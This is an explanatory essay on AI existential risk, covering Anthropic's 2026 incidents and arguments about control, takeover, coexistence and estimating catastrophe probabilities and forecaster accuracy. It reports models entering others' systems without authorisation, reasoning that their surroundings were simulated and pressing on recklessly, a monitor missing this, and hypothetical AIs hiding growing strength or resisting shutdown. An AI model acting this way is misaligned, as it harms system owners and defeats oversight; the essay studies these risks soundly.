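In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic found two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. The model that worried the company most had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated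 version of the exercise, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

The company found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's account of the incidents changed over the summer. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims on the basis of what the models said. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint about a letter the company sent to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter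 back. The incidents could not have happened without the misconfiguration, but it only gave the models an opportunity. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

This evidence supports Ngo's claim that developers' tools for shaping AI behaviour are inadequate, since the company didn't want this behaviour and its tests before release had shown no sign of it. It doesn't support the claim that AI will develop large goals of its own, because so far as anyone can tell, the models' goal was to finish the exercise. A small goal can still lead to serious harm if a system pursues it recklessly and has enough ability and access.

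### Would capability turn into control?

Ngo thought misaligned AI could gain control through superior intelligence, new technology and coordination among many systems. How likely this is depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they constrain it and how well they cooperate. In his interview with Filan, he expected a noticeable build-up but doubted that governments would react in time. The world took decades to start taking global warming seriously, and even the coronavirus took months or years to change how people thought.

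AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists several objections. One is that competence is only one form of power and may not outweigh all the others. Another is that corporations are more capable than any individual and have somewhat different goals from the public, yet they haven't taken control of the future from humans. The usual reply is that a corporation needs people to do its work, and they can refuse orders, talk to journalists or leave. A company staffed by AI would lose much of that restraint.

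For now, AI systems' lack of capability seems to be the main thing keeping people safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but that if it existed, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, says the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

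METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, the present safety of these systems depends mostly on limits to their capabilities, which AI companies are working hardest to overcome.

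Writing with Bommasani in November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argued that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's own progress will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They think that many AI executives, and even some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They also want societies to rely on many defences, of which alignment is only one, and regard resilience as the most neglected.

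This is a strong argument about uses of AI that need somebody's permission, such as a new drug, which can't reach patients until a regulator approves it. It is less reassuring about an AI that acts without permission, as the models in the 2026 incidents did. The evidence on whether monitoring can catch such behaviour is mixed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught it, but a separate monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the worst case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

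Institutions also have to be willing to slow development. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the losses from falling behind are too great. Delay helps only if people use the time, and if the organisations best placed to impose it don't lose business by doing so.

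### Could people and misaligned AI live in peace?

Two parties with different goals don't have to fight. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because both sides lose something in a war, there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose people and AI are dividing resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 90 − 10 = 80, and people can expect 10 − 10 = 0. A deal is still possible, but it would leave people with at most 20.

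The calculation also assumes that both sides will keep the deal. An AI that is growing stronger could accept an even split now and demand a better one later. People who foresaw this would have a reason to act first, and the AI would have a reason to hide how strong it was becoming.

Trade could raise the value of peace. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it could gain by leaving them the work where its lead was smallest, a principle economists call comparative advantage. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein built on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They observed that people can now switch off an AI or take whatever it has, so an AI with goals of its own would have little to lose by resisting. They proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Each side could then expect a long series of profitable exchanges that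 a conflict would end.

But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. If a machine could use a farmer's land and water to produce far more than the farmer does, the value of the farmer's labour might not cover the rent. Legal rights would also let AI systems build up wealth that could later make them impossible to resist. The proposal looks most useful while AI can already cause serious trouble but still needs people.

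In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for powerful machines to share our laws than our values. Younger people don't seize the savings of the retired, partly because the same property laws protect everyone else. AI systems that relied on law to keep peace among themselves might hesitate to break it to rob us. But legal systems have often protected one group while allowing it to take from another, as colonial property law did. AI Impacts notes that most colonised countries eventually regained their independence, but their rulers were also human, had much the same abilities, and still needed their labour and markets.

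### Losing control without a conflict

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could also lose control even if every AI did roughly as its users asked. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to keep a large number of people reasonably content.

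If AI does the work more cheaply, governments and companies need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the rules, and AI-made news and entertainment can shape what voters want. Each change makes the others harder to resist. No single decision has to look like a surrender, because at each step the person or firm that hands a task to AI is better off than one that refuses.

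AI Impacts lists two objections to a closely related argument, "loss of control via inferiority". The first is that people already use software far better than they are at particular decisions without being disempowered. A driver who follows a satnav still chooses the destination. The second is that people could track which AI systems have proved trustworthy and make them compete for users, as they do with companies. Both objections are reasonable while people have money to spend and officials have to answer to them, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens as those conditions weaken.

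A slow change gives people longer to notice and respond, but it may be hard to steer. An exchange in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of comments on Ngo's report, compares a single early AI that quickly takes control with many generations of AI that gradually come to make up most of the economy. Changing the single AI's goals would have an enormous influence, but in the gradual case it is much harder to predict what any change made now would do.

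This route needs neither a hostile AI nor one with large goals of its own. It also reverses the "normal technology" argument by making institutions the means by which people lose influence. But it predicts a sequence of political choices over many years, and people have often changed course when a new arrangement began to hurt them. The evidence for it so far is mostly that the incentives exist.

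### The premise that matters most

Disagreement about the more familiar danger, in which AI takes control against people's wishes, is mostly about whether AI will have large-scale, long-term goals. Those who see AI as a tool deny that it will. Confidence that institutions can manage AI also depends to some extent on AI not having such goals, because an AI that had them might try to get round safety rules, which a hazard like electricity can't do. Institutions have long experience of fraudsters and hostile states that try to get round rules, but none of opponents much more capable than everyone enforcing them.

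Benton thinks that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than any human, whose "drives and desires" may diverge from those of their overseers. The incidents of 2026 don't yet support the claim about drives, because they involved models that went much too far in pursuing tasks people had given them. As companies train AI on work that lasts months and spans whole organisations, some of its goals may come to extend beyond its assignments, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell in advance whether they will.

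## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Humanity has never lost control of the future to a more capable AI, so estimating the probability of that requires another method. Many people offer a figure, often under the name "P(doom)", but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. "Doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both say 10 per cent may have different events in mind.

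It is sometimes possible to make a good estimate of the chance of something unprecedented. Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid hit the Earth hard enough to wreck civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as an exception. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The unknowns about AI include how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a theory of either that would support the same kind of extrapolation.

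### Choosing what to count

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new case. Any single event belongs to many classes, and different classes give different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described this problem in 1949. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. A forecaster could still have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

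For AI, the choice of reference class matters far more. We can see this with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance of its happening next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the event has the same unknown chance in each, and that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. In effect, it adds two imaginary trials to the record, one where the event happened and one where it didn't, so the answer is never zero.

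The counts for the first two classes below are invented round numbers. The last class has one historical case, the rise of humans.

| What AI counts as | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new technology | 1,000 | 0 | 1/1,002, or about 0.1% |
| A technology that people feared would end humanity | 20 | 0 | 1/22, or about 4.5% |
| The arrival of a much more capable species | 1 | 1 | 2/3, or about 67% |

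The highest answer is more than 600 times the lowest, and all three classes have obvious faults. Most new technologies are tools such as looms and tin-openers, and we can learn little from them about machines that make plans. The 4.5 per cent for technology scares depends almost entirely on the length of the list. A historian who found 80 more scares would cut it to about 1 per cent without learning anything about AI. The last class has a single member, which people chose because they already knew how it turned out. The rule gives one half when there are no cases at all, so it would give the same chance of AI making everybody immortal.

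Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. Others have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, by contrast, treats probabilities as things that people construct using models, so we should expect different reference classes to give different answers. That may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but anyone making a decision still has to choose between 0.1 per cent and 67 per cent.

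### What a record without catastrophes can show

The fact that something has never happened is evidence that it is unlikely, though often weaker evidence than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 0.95<sup>77</sup>, or about 2 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance would have been 46 per cent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent with a risk of 0.1 per cent. The record therefore favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, although one risk is ten times the other.

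*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If nature had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving 300,000 years, as we have, would be less than one in a trillion. The paper leaves out man-made dangers because our ancestors never faced them. For the same reason, we can't use humanity's long survival to estimate the risk from AI.

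The record of past catastrophes may also be biased, because a species that had died out would not be around to count them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the example of the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago and helped to end the age of the dinosaurs. It argues that humans would not exist today if the impact had been either smaller or larger. People can therefore observe only a past that allowed them to exist, and the paper concludes that they tend to underestimate catastrophic risk.

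Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that estimates from the historical record aren't biased by the "anthropic shadow", the histories that nobody could have lived to observe. Suppose a gunman tosses a coin to choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and another with five, then spins the cylinder and fires at you once. If you survive, the odds are five to one that he picked the safer gun. Your survival is evidence about which gun he picked, even though you could never have observed the other outcome. The usual reply is that a large enough universe will contain survivors whatever the odds, and none of them will find a fatal catastrophe in their past. Philosophers haven't settled which of these arguments fits our own case.

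The dispute makes little difference to estimates of AI risk so far, because the record covers current systems and the worry is about what people may build later. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* considers plotting deaths caused by AI and extending the trend, as analysts have done with deaths from terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are perhaps the closest equivalent to small asteroid impacts, but no known law connects the frequency of such incidents with the chance of losing control of AI altogether.

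### Carlsmith's six premises

When something has never happened, a forecaster can estimate its chance by breaking the question into smaller ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He split the question into a series of premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

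| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
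| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40 per cent lower the product most. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But developers only need one that behaves in the conditions it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing everything. Raising both figures to 80 per cent makes the product 21 per cent, and lowering both to 10 per cent makes it 0.3 per cent.

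He treated his 5 per cent as a rough estimate. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Anyone who now takes the first two premises as certain and keeps his original figures for the rest also gets about 10 per cent.

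The product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for other ways AI might seize power. He left out cases where AI gives the wrong people power, and his premises also don't cover a gradual loss of human influence without power-seeking AI.

### Do long chains make a danger look too small?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and so no more than about 2 per cent overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an educational website, uses this to show how the method can fail. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75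 per cent. Trump had passed four stages against expectations, so he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed and more likely to pass the remaining stages too.

Hidden links of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose six premises all depend on whether AI is hard to control, but are otherwise independent. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being true if AI is hard to control and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Someone who thinks hard and easy equally likely will give each premise 50 per cent on its own, and multiplying the six gives 1.6 per cent. The correct answer is about 27 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is hard to control, and in that case all six premises have a 53 per cent chance of being true together. The easy case adds almost nothing. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities deal with this in principle, but people find it difficult to imagine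 properly that several doubtful things have already happened.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent came largely from the way the argument was divided into premises. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50 per cent, so *n* premises tend to produce an answer of about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 1.6 per cent for six premises and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares, who is far more pessimistic, got 77 per cent from three premises and about 69 per cent from six, even though he was on guard against the effect.

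Soares also showed that one can use the same method to estimate the chance of survival instead of disaster. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith had restated his own argument in terms of survival, but as a list of ways to escape, any one of which would be enough. Soares thought a fair test would compare a list of requirements that must all be met for disaster with a list that must all be met for survival.

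In his replies to the comments, Carlsmith questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. People might manage with less than 20 years, for instance. He thought that some claims do depend on many separate things and should be broken into parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also pointed out that his three-premise version had given about 5 per cent as well, and doubted that anyone could say that using three premises artificially lowered the number. That is a reasonable defence, though he had admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

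People also make the opposite mistake. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave higher figures. But an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break, with or without an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

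Accounts of AI takeover contain many causes and details, so the conjunction fallacy may make them seem more likely than they are. Carlsmith shared this concern. His argument seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. But a low estimate isn't automatically a cautious one. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online posting of his report, objected to calling high probabilities of catastrophe extreme and very low ones conservative.

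A chain of premises is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Soares and Carlsmith, for example, could see that they disagreed much more about how hard alignment is than about whether powerful AI would arrive. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so nobody can simply correct the final figure for it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every method so far leaves out the chance that the reasoning contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this can matter when a calculation gives a very low probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

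P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound.

Suppose the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall chance of disaster is then P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

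The chance that a scientific paper is wrong may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many papers with mistakes are never retracted. A mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heated it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but they left the effect of one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

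Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter on contact. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion a year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can look back. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't always mean that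 the danger is greater, and if Thomas is right about survivorship, this flaw may have been less serious than it seemed.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists gave three arguments against this. First, several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. Third, if they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised the use of several independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that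 both fail is one in a million.

They still thought that the safety report should not be treated as final. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the combined argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good reason to assume it was. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrations. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, as nearly everybody expected, but that is little help in judging whether the prior risk was one in a million or far less.

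The weakest point in the method is P(X | not A), because a bad argument can easily have a true conclusion. One in 1,000 may be far too high for something as strange as a black hole swallowing the planet, and it is hard to see how anyone would check. The same reasoning might seem to imply that nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the risks cancel. They accept that their own argument may be mistaken. Even if the chance of that is 90 per cent, the estimated risk still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

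Physicists still sometimes quote extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of the black-hole analysis spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Even a one in a billion chance that the analysis was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, would give a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, ten thousand billion billion times larger.

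For AI, the formula matters most for people who are nearly certain. A sceptic might be 90 per cent sure of an argument that AI can't possibly take over. If the risk would be 2 per cent should the argument fail, the sceptic's overall estimate should be 0.2 per cent, not zero. Someone whose argument makes disaster 99 per cent likely, but who is only 80 per cent sure of the argument and would otherwise say 10 per cent, should come down to about 81 per cent. The formula could raise or lower a middling estimate like Carlsmith's 5 per cent. If his argument has an even chance of being unsound, the estimate falls to 3 per cent for someone who would otherwise say 1 per cent, and rises to 12.5 per cent for someone who would otherwise say 20 per cent.

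### Do such numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't mind people making such forecasts for research or private decisions, but they object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent isn't enough. They also complain that the figures don't communicate much. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent.

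A forecaster's track record doesn't help much with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second would report a one in a million risk as one in a hundred. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better.

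*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who manage risks have always worked with rough and disputed probabilities. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers warned NASA of the danger without data from large statistical trials. Officials couldn't avoid the choice by waiting for better numbers, because not launching was also a decision. Carlsmith similarly says that actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. He prefers a shaky number to a phrase like "significant risk" because a number lets other people see exactly where they disagree.

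A reader makes a related objection in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Another comment raises a problem for anyone estimating the risk. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that people do nothing about it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make it controllable in order to sell it. Any probability of disaster from AI therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it.

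A decision implies a probability only in a limited sense. Suppose a safety test would delay a new AI system at a cost of $50 billion, and would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster if one was coming. Judged by expected cost alone, the test is worth doing if the chance of that disaster is above 0.5 per cent. Officials who skip it are acting as if the chance were lower, but they haven't committed to any particular figure. They may also have skipped it for another reason, such as believing that the law doesn't let them require it.

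A range is often enough for a choice like this. Officials who think the chance is between 1 and 20 per cent should require the test, and those who think it is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent should not. If the range runs from 0.1 to 5 per cent, expected cost gives no clear answer. Picking a single number from the range would produce one, but without evidence for that number, it would only hide the fact that the officials were guessing.

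## What do forecasters say, and how good have their forecasts been?

Officials who face a range of forecasts too wide to act on can turn to people with a good record of prediction. After a tournament on world politics run by a US intelligence research agency, Philip Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2 per cent of entrants "superforecasters". The word now refers to generalists whose forecasts have been measured and found highly accurate on short-range questions, usually no more than two years ahead. Nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes, so this skill may not carry over to them. AI specialists know more about the technology but may be no better at predicting where it will lead.

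### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether the two groups could change each other's minds about threats to humanity. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

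The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In percentage points, the two groups differed more on AI than on any other threat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly 18 per cent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2 per cent of nuclear ones.

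Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, summarises the teams' arguments. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

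The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. The participants who did best at this gave lower risks, with a median of 0.088 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters.

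This is weak support for the low estimates. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their higher scores therefore don't show that the group's forecasts are right.

Four months of discussion and the offer of money changed very few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would come soon enough to prove them wrong. The paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first pattern is ambiguous, though,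 because people would also forecast that way if the danger really were decades away.

Some of the causes may have been more ordinary. In comments under the announcement, participants described hastily written notes and replies that came so late that they had forgotten the question. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A different set of experts might have given a different median.

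### How accurate were the forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published its first accuracy results that September. The biggest surprises were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
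|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are closer to one large surprise than to four, because a forecaster who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong on every row. The experts also did badly, but better than the superforecasters.

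Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public.

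Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions it is hard to do better than assuming that things will continue as they are. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

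The success of the "no change" rule is very little evidence about the risk from AI. Anyone using it to forecast an AI catastrophe would have been right every year so far, and would stay right until the year a catastrophe happened. The two rules also produce different forecasts when a trend is steep. "No change" would have been a very poor way to forecast AI test scores, which had been rising quickly for years.

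The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the least accurate. The study used 38 questions on several subjects, so it could have missed a modest link, but for now the accuracy results don't show whether 0.38 or 3 per cent is the better estimate.

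More recent scoring found a similar pattern for AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts, including Todd, also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, but their forecasts of the technology were closer than those of more neutral people. We can't infer from their record on capabilities whether they are right about danger.

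AI systems are now good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes their results on the institute's own test, and the institute has started publishing AI-generated estimates of catastrophic risk. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends beyond ordinary questions. It is also uncertain how far the success of human superforecasters extends beyond such questions.

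### What were the two sides disagreeing about?

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, this time with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

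The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and many of those who changed their estimates said that the discussions weren't the reason. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. It did not include a permanent loss of control that left people numerous and comfortable.

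The Forecasting Research Institute ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. The two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent.

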